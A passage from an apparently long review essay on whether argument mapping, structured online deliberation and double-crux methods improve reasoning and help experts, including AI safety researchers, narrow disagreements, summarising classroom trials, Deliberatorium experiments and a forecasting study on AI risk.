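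*Record Sufficiency* (2026) compares IBIS, QOC and architecture decision records, and points out that none of them has a place for the authority or rule that settled a matter, how far the resulting status extends, what it does not establish, or how someone can challenge it. A software team can manage without this information because its members know who decided and can revisit their own choice. Readers of a research record would often need it, so an entry that called the risk from open weights small would also have to state which models it covered and where to send a counterexample.

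The design evidence applies more directly inside the organisations that act on AI safety arguments. An AI company that releases a model in stages has managers, deadlines and a product, and a team there will have to decide how to release the next model a few months later. If the first team chose staged release to give its testers time to look for flaws, the next could ask how many flaws they found and whether the delay was long enough. A grantmaker could do the same with its reasons for funding a line of research. These records would cover only a small part of the wider debate, and companies might keep them private, but each would have a specific author and reader and would concern a decision that somebody has to make again.

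## Does mapping arguments make individuals reason better?

Engineers keep a design rationale to help whoever has to revisit the design, but teachers who assign argument maps hope that drawing them will help students reason better in general, even without a map. Advocates of mapping have more evidence for this benefit than for any other.

### What mapping courses achieve

Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. Students in each study took a test of critical thinking before and after the course. The studies used different tests, so he converted each result to an effect size:

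effect size = (average score after − average score before) / standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures how widely students' scores are spread, so an effect size of 0.5 means the average student improved by half that spread. Van Gelder then averaged the results, giving larger studies more weight, and got about 0.7. The average was 0.85 for the fifteen studies of the most intensive courses, in which mapping was the main activity and the teachers were good at it.

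Some of this improvement would have happened anyway. Van Gelder subtracted 0.11, another review's estimate of how much students gain from a semester at university, which left about 0.6 overall and 0.7 for the intensive courses. By comparison, a 2015 review by Abrami and colleagues, summarised in TUM Clearing House's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*, found an average gain of 0.30 from teaching critical thinking by any method. With a gain of 0.30, a student who took the course would outscore one who didn't nearly 60% of the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for a gain of 0.6.

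Mapping courses therefore look about twice as effective as the average course. But Abrami and colleagues also found that courses combining realistic problems, discussion and mentoring had an average gain of 0.57, almost as high as for mapping courses. Intensive mapping courses usually include plenty of homework and a skilled teacher, so the maps may not account for all of the gain. Van Gelder acknowledges that his analysis was a work in progress and that many of the 26 studies were unpublished. He adds that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a mapping course or a similar course without maps.

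### The Princeton seminar

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, came closer to that test. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton University took a 12-week seminar in groups of fifteen. They worked in twos and threes to map arguments from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". The teachers helped students find gaps in their maps and gave each student written feedback every week, but seldom explained the readings. The course was designed to give students at least ten hours of practice a week, including homework.

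The students took Logical Reasoning sections of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. So did a control group of 56 other first-year students, many of whom had wanted a place in the seminar but could not get one. Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the control group about 0.5 more. The control group's gain amounts to an effect size of 0.11, the same figure van Gelder had subtracted.

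Cullen and colleagues report an effect size of 0.71 for the difference between the groups (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). They seem to have divided the difference in improvement by the spread of the improvements, which is narrower than the spread of the scores. Dividing instead by the spread of the first scores, 4.1 questions, gives about 0.52, which is easier to compare with van Gelder's figures.

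The control group also started about 1.5 questions ahead. If that lead was partly luck, some of the seminar students' improvement was a return to their normal level. After adjusting for first scores, Cullen and colleagues estimated the benefit of the seminar at 1.5 questions, or about 0.37 standard deviations of the first scores. That is a real gain for one semester, but much closer to the 0.30 for critical-thinking courses in general.

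Seminar students also wrote better essays. A grader who didn't know who had written them, or what the study was about, compared 15 of their essays with 44 from a philosophy lecture course on the same readings. The seminar essays were better structured and showed a better understanding of the arguments, with an overall effect size of 0.87. Because the sample was small, the range of possible values is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48.

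Cullen and colleagues could not assign students at random because Princeton decided who got into the seminar. They found no significant differences between the groups' first scores or intended majors, but the seminar students may still have been more motivated. A larger problem is that the control students had no special training in analysing arguments, so Cullen and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the maps and how much from months of close reading with individual feedback.

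### Maps against outlines

A trial at the University of Galway separated the effect of argument diagrams from the effect of practice. In the trial, reported in Dwyer's *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (2011), psychology students took six weekly two-hour classes in critical thinking. Some learned with argument maps and others with outlines, in which indented lines of text show which claim each reason or objection belongs to. All of them heard the same recorded lectures and did the same exercises. Two classroom assistants each ran one mapping group and one outlining group. A third set of students had no classes.

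Of the 134 students who began, 81 finished. The table shows the average percentage of questions they got right on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions.

| | Mapping, before → after | Outlining, before → after | No classes, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 48 → 51 | 44 → 50 | 41 → 43 |
| Analysis | 55 → 67 | 49 → 72 | 45 → 58 |
| Evaluation | 46 → 45 | 41 → 41 | 36 → 34 |
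| Inductive reasoning | 49 → 59 | 42 → 58 | 40 → 50 |

Mapping did not beat outlining. The three groups' scores on the whole test did not differ significantly after Dwyer adjusted for their initial scores. The mapping and outlining groups both did better than the controls on inductive reasoning, and the outlining group also did better on analysis. The published account, *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2011), also reports that the mapping group did better than the controls on evaluation, but the table shows that no group's evaluation score rose.

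The trial was too small to show that maps and outlines are equally good. Dwyer had calculated that he needed about 40 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but the groups averaged 27. The classes also lasted only 12 hours, about a tenth of the practice time at Princeton, and longer training might produce an advantage for maps. But in this trial the outliners' scores rose more than the mappers' on every row except evaluation, where neither group improved.

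Van Gelder's pool includes this trial, so it counts towards the average gain from mapping even though students who used outlines did at least as well. A later trial, *An evaluation of argument mapping as a method of enhancing critical thinking* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2012), compared an online mapping course with no course. The 74 students took a different test, and those who had the course did better on it overall. The trial had no outlining group, so the result is evidence for the course but doesn't show whether the maps themselves helped.

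This is fairly good news for a shared record of AI safety arguments, because an outline takes less work to make than a diagram and is easier to put on a web page. The boxes and arrows may be unnecessary if the benefit comes from working out which claim each reason supports.

### What the tests measure

All these gains were measured with tests that some researchers distrust. Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, concluded that most critical thinking tests fail the usual standards for a good test. She argued that even a test that gives consistent scores may mostly measure intelligence or careful reading. Cullen and colleagues, who included van der Brugge, criticise the California test in particular. Its questions don't measure one skill very consistently, and its two versions differ in difficulty but share some identical or nearly identical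 questions. A student who takes both versions may therefore improve partly by remembering the first.

Defenders have looked for better comparisons and better tests in response. Davies and colleagues cite before-and-after studies of students and intelligence analysts, and comparisons with other groups or with averages from other reviews. This evidence helps show that the improvement is larger than usual, but it doesn't correct for a bad test. The Princeton study answered the objection better by using the LSAT, which gives consistent scores and predicts academic performance well.

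But the gains from mapping can also look smaller on the LSAT. Cullen and colleagues cite another project in which students took both tests, and the effect on the LSAT was a third as large as on the California test. At that ratio, van Gelder's average of 0.7 would be about 0.23 on the LSAT. The effect at Princeton was much larger, so the choice of test alone can't explain the difference between the Princeton results and van Gelder's. The Princeton students' harder texts and individual feedback may have helped, and the difference may also be partly due to who the students were.

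Van der Brugge still thinks the case for argument mapping is clearer than for any other method of teaching critical thinking. She suspects it works mainly by giving teachers and students something to discuss, because a map lets a teacher see exactly where a student has misread an argument. She would drop "critical thinking" as a goal and teach students to read well and understand the basic structure of arguments. That aim is more modest, but both skills would help someone starting to read about AI safety.

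The wider literature has similar weaknesses. *Charting the Field* (Chang, Lin and Hwang, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of argument-mapping tools in higher education and classified 34 as quasi-experiments, which compare groups without assigning people to them at random. More than half of the 45 had fewer than 50 participants. At least one of the 34, a study from Galway, did assign students at random, so the review somewhat understates how many studies used random assignment. The correction notice reprints the article, including its call for large randomised trials.

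### Reading a map that someone else made

In all the courses described so far, students made maps themselves. But most people who use a field's shared record would only read it, so they would miss the practice that seems to produce much of the benefit.

In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, the Galway researchers Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) tested reading separately. They gave 400 students ten minutes to study an argument from Horn's charts on whether computers can think, either as a map or as prose. Those who read the map remembered more of the argument but understood it no better.

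Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, repeated the comparison with 131 students, then with 286 students on a new topic, whether aggression has biological causes. In the recall test, students read a claim followed by "because" or "but" and filled in the missing reason or objection. In the comprehension test, they decided whether each of twelve statements supported or opposed the main claim.

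| Argument studied | Test | Map | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 30 statements, in a lecture hall | Recall, out of 28 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| | Comprehension, out of 12 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Computers, 30 statements, alone in a booth | Recall, out of 28 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| | Comprehension, out of 12 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Aggression, 30 statements | Recall at once, out of 24 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| | Recall a week later, out of 24 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
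| Aggression, 50 statements | Recall at once, out of 24 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| | Recall a week later, out of 24 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Reading a map helped students remember the argument immediately afterward, but after a week the difference was no longer statistically significant. Comprehension was poor in both groups. Map readers scored barely above the average of 6 out of 12 expected from guessing, although the map showed how the statements were connected. In either format, students also remembered less from 50 statements than from 30, and Horn's complete charts are many times larger.

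Dwyer and colleagues suggest that one introductory lecture may not have been enough to teach students to read a map. That is plausible, since the students had been reading prose for years. But most visitors to a public record would not get an introductory lecture.

In a third experiment, 136 students filled in the blanks in a map, filled in the blanks in an outline, or summarised the text in their own way. Their average recall scores were 9.4, 7.8 and 4.8 out of 24, respectively. The map and outline groups both scored higher than the summary group, but the difference between the map and outline groups was not significant. A record might therefore help readers more if it left them something to do, such as choosing the premise that an objection attacks before seeing the answer.

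*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied whether maps help people judge an argument rather than remember it. It showed 204 people an AI system's reasoning on a series of questions, either as text or as an argument map with shortened wording. On verbal reasoning questions, people who saw maps matched their trust in the AI more closely to whether it was right. The benefit was greater on harder questions and among people who scored higher on analytical thinking, which is encouraging for a record meant for specialists. But participants found the maps more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual questions, maps made people's trust less accurate, even though people liked them better than text.

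People in an experiment read what they are given, but a researcher can choose to read an essay instead of an argument map. Researchers may not use a record that is tiring to read, even if it improves their judgement, so the record would probably need a good prose version alongside the map.

The classroom results apply more directly to people entering AI safety. An introductory course could have students map a few central texts, such as Carlsmith's report, and get weekly comments from someone who knows the debate. Van Gelder says instructors with strong mapping skills are in short supply, so it would be hard to find enough people to give those comments.

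There is much less evidence about experts. The Galway students were new to the arguments and had little reason to care who was right. A specialist reading a map of the takeoff dispute would already know most of the arguments and might have defended one side for years. She could look up the replies while writing, so she wouldn't need to memorise them, but she would have to take them seriously when they counted against her. None of these experiments tested whether people do this. A more relevant experiment would give AI safety researchers the same arguments as either a map or prose, ask them to write a response, and count how many of the known objections they addressed.

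## Do groups deliberate better with a shared map?

Most of those experiments tested students one at a time, but a shared record of AI safety arguments would have many contributors who disagree with one another. Researchers have also had whole groups argue on a map, and in two trials they compared the map with an ordinary online forum. Map users in one trial repeated fewer ideas but also produced far fewer, and map users in the other wrote fewer rude posts. None of the researchers checked whether points a group had settled stayed settled.

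### What counts as better deliberation?

Political scientists often grade discussions with the Discourse Quality Index. Coders grade each speech in a transcript on how well the speaker justifies a demand and how respectfully the speaker treats opposing arguments, among other things. A bare demand gets the lowest grade for justification. Speakers score higher if they explain how a reason supports the demand, and higher still if they give several such reasons or explore one in depth.

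In *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites*, Bächtiger and Lindell used the index to compare three kinds of discussion. Their benchmark was four closed-door sessions in which a Swiss parliamentary committee discussed a constitutional article on language. Independent coders had considered these sessions close to ideal. They were compared with debates from four national parliaments and with Europolis, a 2009 event at which European citizens discussed migration in small groups.

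| Discussion | Speeches with well-developed reasons | Explicitly respectful | Disrespectful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss committee, four sessions | 68% | 39% | 7% |
| Parliamentary debates | 39% | 12% | 24% |
| Europolis | 10% | 16% | 4% |

Members of parliament gave fuller reasons than the citizens at Europolis but were disrespectful much more often. Scores for reasoning and respect don't show whether a debate is making progress, because a politician could give the same well-reasoned, polite speech every year and score highly each time.

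Repetition has a closer connection to cumulative disagreement. Tanasijevic and Böhm, in *A New Approach to Large-Scale Deliberation*, measured it by letting forum users mark one another's comments as "agree", "disagree", "off-topic" or "repetition". Each user then got a score:

originality = 1 − ("repetition" ratings received / all ratings received)

Someone whose comments received 40 ratings, two of them "repetition", would score 0.95. This measure is easy to compute, but a reader can choose only one of the four ratings, so someone who agrees with a repeated comment may mark it "agree" instead. Readers also can't recognise a repetition unless they have seen the earlier version, so a comment that repeated an argument from the 2008 foom debate would look original to most newcomers.

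The other common measures are participation, opinion change and accuracy. Participation is a poor measure of progress, because people can participate actively while repeating the same arguments. Opinion change is a better sign if it follows from something people learned in the discussion. Accuracy would be the most useful measure, but researchers rarely test it, partly because many of the questions they give groups, such as which electoral law a country should adopt, have no known right answer.

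### How the Deliberatorium works

Much of the evidence about groups and maps comes from the Deliberatorium, originally called the Collaboratorium, which Mark Klein of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has been developing since 2007. Klein (2007), in *The MIT Collaboratorium*, chose a version of IBIS in which arguments can reply to one another and each post holds a single question, answer (which Klein calls an idea) or argument.

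Suppose a user thinks that everyone should drive hybrid cars because they burn less fuel, even though the batteries are expensive. On a forum, the user would say all of this in one post. In the Deliberatorium, the user has to find the question about making personal transport more efficient, add hybrids as an answer, and attach one argument for and one against. If somebody has already suggested hybrids, the user adds only the missing arguments. Another user who expects batteries to get cheaper can attach an objection to the argument about cost, but may not reword that argument to weaken it.

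A new post can stay hidden until a moderator approves it. Moderators check that it makes a single point, has the right label and is in the right place. They can move or relabel a post themselves, and if it needs more work, they explain to the author how to fix it. They are not supposed to judge whether the argument is any good.

Klein expected this to reduce repetition. He thought that as a forum discussion gets longer, it becomes harder to find out whether someone has already made a point, so people make it again and the discussion gets longer still. On a map, all the answers to a question are in one place, and an author can look there before posting. People also can't take over the discussion by repeating themselves, because the map changes only when somebody adds something new.

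This works only if everyone looks for the same point in the same place. In AI safety, the argument that companies will cut corners to beat their rivals could go under timelines, takeoff or regulation. Klein realised that people might divide up a subject differently and build competing branches without noticing. He suggested, among other things, having experts lay out the main questions first. *Enabling Large-Scale Deliberation Using Attention-Mediation Metrics* takes up how to direct people to the parts of a map where their attention would be most useful, which also gets harder as the map grows.

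Klein also proposed that the software compare the ideas people vote for with the arguments they rate highly. If someone gives high ratings to all the arguments against hybrids and still votes for hybrids, the software would prompt that person to reconsider. Klein thought such a mismatch would suggest bias, but it could also mean the person has a reason that nobody has put on the map. A record of cruxes would need to include that reason.

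### From Naples to the Italian Democratic Party

Klein was unsure whether a large group would do this much work. Earlier mapping projects had typically involved about ten people, often with a facilitator to draw the map. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate*, he ran the first field test in December 2007 with two researchers from the University of Naples. About 200 students used the system to discuss biofuels, but the test had no forum group for comparison. *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation* (Calabretta, 2012) describes a later trial as the first to include a systematic comparison with a forum.

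Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) describes the later trial, in which supporters of the Italian Democratic Party discussed how to reform the country's electoral law. The researchers randomly divided 640 people into four groups of 160 with a similar mix of backgrounds. Two groups used the Deliberatorium and two used a forum that looked much the same. All four groups had three weeks to discuss the law and then a week to vote, though the vote didn't bind the party. Of the 640 people, 373 logged in at least once and 194 posted something.

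| | Map | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 78 | 290 |
| Hours of moderation during the discussion | 42 | 3 |
| Hours spent turning the discussion into a map afterwards | None | 160 |

Forum users produced nearly four times as many ideas, while map users made more than twice as many arguments about each idea. The forum could still have produced more arguments in total. If map users had averaged four arguments per idea and forum users one and a half, the totals would have been 312 on the map and 435 on the forum. Map users may also have said more about each idea because they had fewer ideas to discuss.

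*Reply structure and participation in online conversations enabled by argumentation platforms* (Quinto, 2020) found that the forum produced more redundant ideas than the map. This is the best evidence that a map reduces repetition, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the map or the forum. But moderators on the map checked every post, while those on the forum only removed spam and abuse. A forum moderator who merged duplicate ideas might have achieved some of the same reduction.

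The map and the forum each took about half an hour of work per idea. Participedia compares the total hours, which were 42 for the map and 163 for the forum, but the forum needed most of its hours only because the researchers wanted to turn it into a map afterwards. If its 290 ideas include duplicates, the forum took more work per distinct idea. Map moderators did most of their work in the first week, while people were learning the system, so a longer discussion might need less of their time per post. A record for AI safety would benefit less from this, because new people would keep arriving and making beginners' mistakes.

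In *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate*, Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2018) report that forum users rated their groups' collaboration more highly than map users did. Map users spent more of their effort viewing and rating other people's posts and made fewer self-referential arguments. Iandoli and colleagues also found more activity on the forum, but Spada, Klein and colleagues report in *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms* that the choice of software did not significantly change activity or retention. The two accounts may differ because reading and rating can also count as activity.

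Quinto's analysis of who replied to whom is more encouraging for the map. The forum discussion centered more on a few people, while the map produced more connections between subgroups. This could help in AI safety if newcomers' objections otherwise get less attention than familiar ones from well-known people. But the Italian participants all supported the same party, knew they were taking part in research, and mostly had less to defend than someone who has argued publicly since 2008 that AI takeoff will be fast.

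### Fewer rude posts

*The Medium is the Message* reports a later trial without moderators, in which Klein randomly assigned more than 800 people, nearly all in the UK, to discuss eight newspaper articles on a map or on a forum. A Google program then rated each post from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning the kind of rudeness that makes people leave a discussion. The average was 0.14 for the 812 posts on the map and 0.19 for the 915 on the forum. Posts that scored above 0.3 were half as common on the map.

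Klein suggests that forum users compete for attention as new posts pile up, and that one way to get it is to be more extreme than everyone else. On a map, a point keeps its place, and readers can see which arguments support it. The trial fits this explanation but didn't test it directly. People may also have written more formally because the software prompted them for questions and arguments, which could have lowered their scores even if they were no kinder to one another. Klein acknowledges that the program makes mistakes, such as giving a score of only 0.04 to a sarcastic remark that called someone a "quote unquote expert".

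This trial had no moderators, so it gives better evidence than the Italian one that the map itself affects how people write. But average toxicity was low in both groups, and Klein did not report whether map users repeated themselves less. Rudeness may drive people away from AI safety debates too, but reducing it would not by itself have helped Christiano and Yudkowsky work out where they differed.

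### Students, Kialo and the genetic engineering debate

The remaining studies of maps lacked a comparison group. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Exploring the Effects of Argument Map-Supported Online Group Debate Activities* (2022), 42 education students at Zhejiang University in China held weekly debates on shared online maps for five weeks. Opposing teams of four or five worked on the same map and used colours to show whether a point came with evidence. Two coders then marked features of each post as positive or negative, and the researchers calculated:

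depth of critical thinking = (positive marks − negative marks) / (positive marks + negative marks)

The score rose steadily from 0.81 in the first debate to 0.90 in the fifth, which means the share of positive marks went from about 90% to 95%. Repeating what someone had already said counted as a negative mark, but so did many other faults, so the score doesn't show whether repetition fell.

The students might have improved just as much without maps. They practised every week, got feedback from the teacher, and debated a different topic each time. They also knew that a larger map would help their grade, which is a poor incentive if the aim is to avoid repetition. All twenty students interviewed said the map gave them a clear picture of the debate. Ten also complained that debating online took a lot of time, and one felt obliged to argue every day.

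Kialo is a public website where people build trees of arguments for and against a claim. Researchers have used its debates as a collection of arguments with the links already labelled, for instance to study how one statement supports or attacks another. This work shows that volunteers can produce maps orderly enough to analyse, but not that they deliberate better there than elsewhere, because people who choose Kialo probably already like orderly arguments. Researchers could still use the public debates to study repetition by counting how often people add an objection that already has a reply on the same map.

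*Issues Mapping* describes an attempt to help people in New Zealand who bitterly disagreed about genetic engineering talk to each other. In 2003 and 2004, Cronin and Jackson interviewed 12 scientists and 12 members of community groups in depth. The interviewees ranked uses of the technology from least to most acceptable. They also placed eight cards, with labels such as "food safety", on a diagram of concentric circles to show what mattered most to them. The researchers turned the answers into charts, and ten of the interviewees discussed the charts in a half-day workshop with a facilitator.

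The resulting "maps" showed people's views rather than their arguments, but they corrected some false impressions. The interviewees had put the environment card in the innermost circle 18 times out of 24, and it was equally central for scientists and community members. Ethical and spiritual issues divided the two groups more. Ten community members placed these near the centre, but only two scientists considered them most central. Participants were surprised by how much they agreed. One no longer assumed that all scientists favoured genetic engineering, although that person's own view of the technology had not changed.

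A similar chart of AI researchers' views might show that people who want to publish model weights worry about misuse as much as those who don't. But the New Zealand workshop also included a shared meal and an exercise in which scientists and community members questioned each other in pairs. It had ten volunteers, and no second workshop was run without the charts for comparison, so nobody can tell how much the charts contributed.

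### What groups achieve without a map

A group can use rules and structure without arranging its arguments on a map. In *Towards Effective Structure-Based Assessment of Arguments and Proposals in Online Deliberation*, Tanasijevic and Böhm (2013) gave about 200 computer science students a forum that looked much like any other, except that the students labelled each comment they wrote as a proposal, an extension of one, an argument for or against it, or something else. Over four weeks they discussed questions such as how to spend €500 for the student body. They wrote 954 comments, very few of which were repetitive or off-topic.

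The students had a reason to avoid repetition, because it could reduce their influence over the decision. In Tanasijevic and Böhm's system, a person's weight is the lowest of eight scores, one of which is originality, so being polite and active can't make up for being repetitive. This may take less work than having moderators check every post for repetition. But the experiment didn't compare the system with an ordinary forum, and a few proposals for spending €500 are much easier to keep track of than eighteen years of arguments about AI takeoff.

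Delphi studies restrict discussion much further. Experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and often some of the reasons behind them, and then answer again. In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and about equally well in two. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

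Many of the Delphi experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could measure accuracy. The results suggest that experts can improve their estimates without having a conversation. A Delphi panel would suit a question such as when AI will be able to do a certain job. It would be less useful for preserving the argument, because a summary of reasons doesn't record which objections people answered or which premises they rejected.

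Deliberative polls, such as Europolis, keep the conversation but add balanced information and moderators. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them briefing materials with arguments on each side, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In a 2021 poll on climate and energy, 962 Americans met online in 104 small groups with an automated moderator, while a control group of 661 only answered the surveys. The participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. On 22 of the 27 questions that had divided Democrats and Republicans most sharply, views changed significantly compared with the control group, and the two parties' average positions moved closer together.

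These changes are larger than any reported in the map trials, but the comparison isn't fair. Few members of the public have studied the arguments about energy policy, so they can learn a lot from a balanced briefing. AI safety specialists would get less from a briefing because they have already heard most of the arguments. It would probably help officials and newcomers more. A briefing also serves part of a map's purpose, because it collects the main arguments on both sides.

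Europolis is also a reason not to rely too much on graded justifications. Only about a tenth of its speeches contained well-developed reasons, even though participants had good information and moderators. If ordinary people in such settings can learn from one another without elaborate arguments, a record doesn't have to require them from every contributor. It could accept a plain objection and let someone else work out which premise it applies to.

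### The map, the moderator or the slower pace?

The Italian trial combined the map with active moderators and a delay before each post appeared, and any of the three could have reduced repetition. The moderators probably deserve much of the credit, because they taught people how to use the system and decided when each post was ready to appear. But the map made their job easier by giving each point a proper place. On a forum, a moderator who wanted to remove duplicates would have to remember the whole discussion or search it again for every new post.

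The slower pace may matter too. Of the twenty students Chen and colleagues interviewed, sixteen said that debating online gave them more time to think, but nine complained that they couldn't support or rebut a point promptly. AI safety researchers already exchange essays over weeks or months, so they would gain little from software that only slowed them down.

An experiment could separate these causes by independently varying whether groups use a map or a forum, whether they have active moderators, and whether their posts appear after a delay, giving eight combinations. Morrell, Smith and Spada, in *The Potential of Argument Visualisation Platforms to Promote Humility in Public Discourse*, describe a randomised trial with a similar design. The trial tested the Deliberatorium and another discussion platform, Pol.is, and separately varied whether groups did a perspective-taking exercise. The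 outcomes included intellectual humility, which is closer than a low toxicity score to what a map of cruxes would need to encourage.

More features won't necessarily help either. Quinto (2021), in *Designing online collaboration for the individual and social good*, compared combinations of visual aids for online discussion. Adding aids improved users' experience up to a point, after which further visual feedback made it worse.

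### Do settled points stay settled?

The two comparisons of maps with forums measured repetition, participation, tone and users' opinions of the software and of one another's collaboration. Neither tested whether the map led people to more accurate conclusions. The discussions were also too short to show whether people would have gone back to old arguments later. The Italian groups argued for three weeks, while in the takeoff dispute years could pass before an old argument came back.

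The other map studies don't answer this either. Chen and colleagues' students changed topics every week, so they had no occasion to reopen a question. The New Zealand participants filled in their final questionnaire only two weeks after the workshop. Even the case study of Southern California Edison's ten years with QuestMap doesn't answer it. Shortall, Itten and colleagues (2022), in *Reason against the machine*, found that research on mass online deliberation has concentrated on technical ways of involving more people, which may help explain why so few studies follow a group after the software trial ends.

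The longest follow-up came from the climate poll, which did not use a map. About a year after the discussions, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections, the organisers surveyed the participants and the control group again. Participants who considered climate more important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, while the control group showed no such link. This suggests that a weekend of discussion can affect people's political choices a year later. But the survey asked people individually about their priorities and votes, so it couldn't show whether the small groups, if brought back together, would have built on their earlier discussion or repeated it.

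## Does finding the crux bring experts closer together?

The groups in those trials could argue about any part of their subject, whereas people who look for a crux set most of it aside. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, had 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will destroy humanity look for cruxes. After two months they were still far apart, and the best crux they had found could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. But they had learned a good deal about where they disagreed.

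### The double crux conversation

*Double Crux*, the article in which CFAR set out its method, describes a conversation that has stalled. Alice wants to put more resources into space exploration, Bob calls this a decadent waste, and neither has anything to add. The method turns their attention to the beliefs behind these opinions:

1. **Find a disagreement** that both people want to understand.
2. **Operationalise it**, which means restating it as something definite. "Space matters" might become "the government should double its space budget".
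3. **Seek double cruxes.** Each person lists claims that would change their mind, and they compare lists. Alice might want the money because she thinks a colony on Mars could soon survive without supplies from Earth. Bob doubts this, but would agree to spend the money if he believed it.
4. **Resonate.** Each person imagines learning the answer and checks that they really would change their mind. If Alice pictures a colony that always needs supplies and still wants the money, she has to look for another crux.
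5. **Repeat**, with the crux as the new disagreement. Alice and Bob might go on to ask whether a colony could grow its own food, and continue until they reach something they can look up or test.

CFAR compared its write-up of the double crux method to a "folk recipe" and said people were still experimenting with how to do it. One commenter on *Double Crux* suspected that the crux contributes little, and that the method may work mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. An experiment could test this by teaching half the pairs of participants the full method and asking the other half only to understand each other. If the commenter is right, a database of cruxes would lose most of the benefit, because it would store only the conversation's result.

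### A crux with probabilities

Alice and Bob's conversation works for people who would switch from yes to no. People who study AI risk often give probabilities instead, so the important question is how far an answer would move their estimates. The Institute asks each person for the probability of the disaster, the probability of the crux, and the probability of the disaster if the crux comes true. Those three numbers determine the probability of the disaster if the crux proves false.

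Suppose Lena and Omar disagree about whether AI will cause a disaster this century, and the crux is whether an AI will escape its developers' control by 2030.

| | Lena | Omar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an escape | 50% | 10% | |
| Disaster if an AI escapes | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Disaster if none does | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| Disaster overall | 20% | 1% | 19 points |

Lena's overall figure is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20, and Omar's is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.01. If an AI escapes, Lena's figure rises to 0.30 and Omar's to 0.10, so the gap grows from 19 percentage points to 20. If none escapes, their figures fall to 0.10 and 0, and the gap shrinks to 10 points. They agree on what the evidence means, but more than half the gap remains either way.

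The crux explains only part of their disagreement. If Omar accepted Lena's 50% for an escape and kept his other answers, his overall figure would rise to 5%. The remaining 15-point gap between them comes from their different views of what would follow an escape, and from Lena's belief that disaster could happen without one.

Lena and Omar should both expect the gap to shrink, because each expects the other to move closer. Lena expects Omar to rise to 5% on average and herself to stay at 20%. Omar expects Lena to fall to 12% on average and himself to stay at 1%. As with the delayed AI model, neither can predict which way their own view will move.

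The Institute takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds on the crux to get a single figure. Lena's odds are 1 to 1 and Omar's are 1 to 9, so the geometric mean is 1 to 3, or 25%. The expected gap is then 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5 points, about a third less than before.

A crux can matter a lot to someone without bringing them closer to an opponent. The Institute therefore also calculates how much of each person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty of a probability p is:

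H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Knowing for certain whether the disaster will happen would remove 100% of a person's uncertainty about it. Learning whether an AI escapes would remove about 6% of Lena's uncertainty and 42% of Omar's, because he would feel completely safe if no AI escaped.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In a forecasting tournament the Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record of predictions, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers objected that the superforecasters had barely seen the arguments before, or that the experts were the wrong people to make them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Institute's follow-up study. It was designed partly to test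 these objections, something people would do more often in a cumulative dispute.

The "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. In April and May 2023 the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant met someone from the other side on a video call, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them, and about an hour on each of four questions.

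| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
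| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The gap narrowed by about five points, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk that spring, soon after GPT-4's release, so those three might well have changed their minds without the study.

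Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written, so it's unlikely that the sceptics simply hadn't heard the case. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper understanding might take longer.

### How much the best cruxes explain

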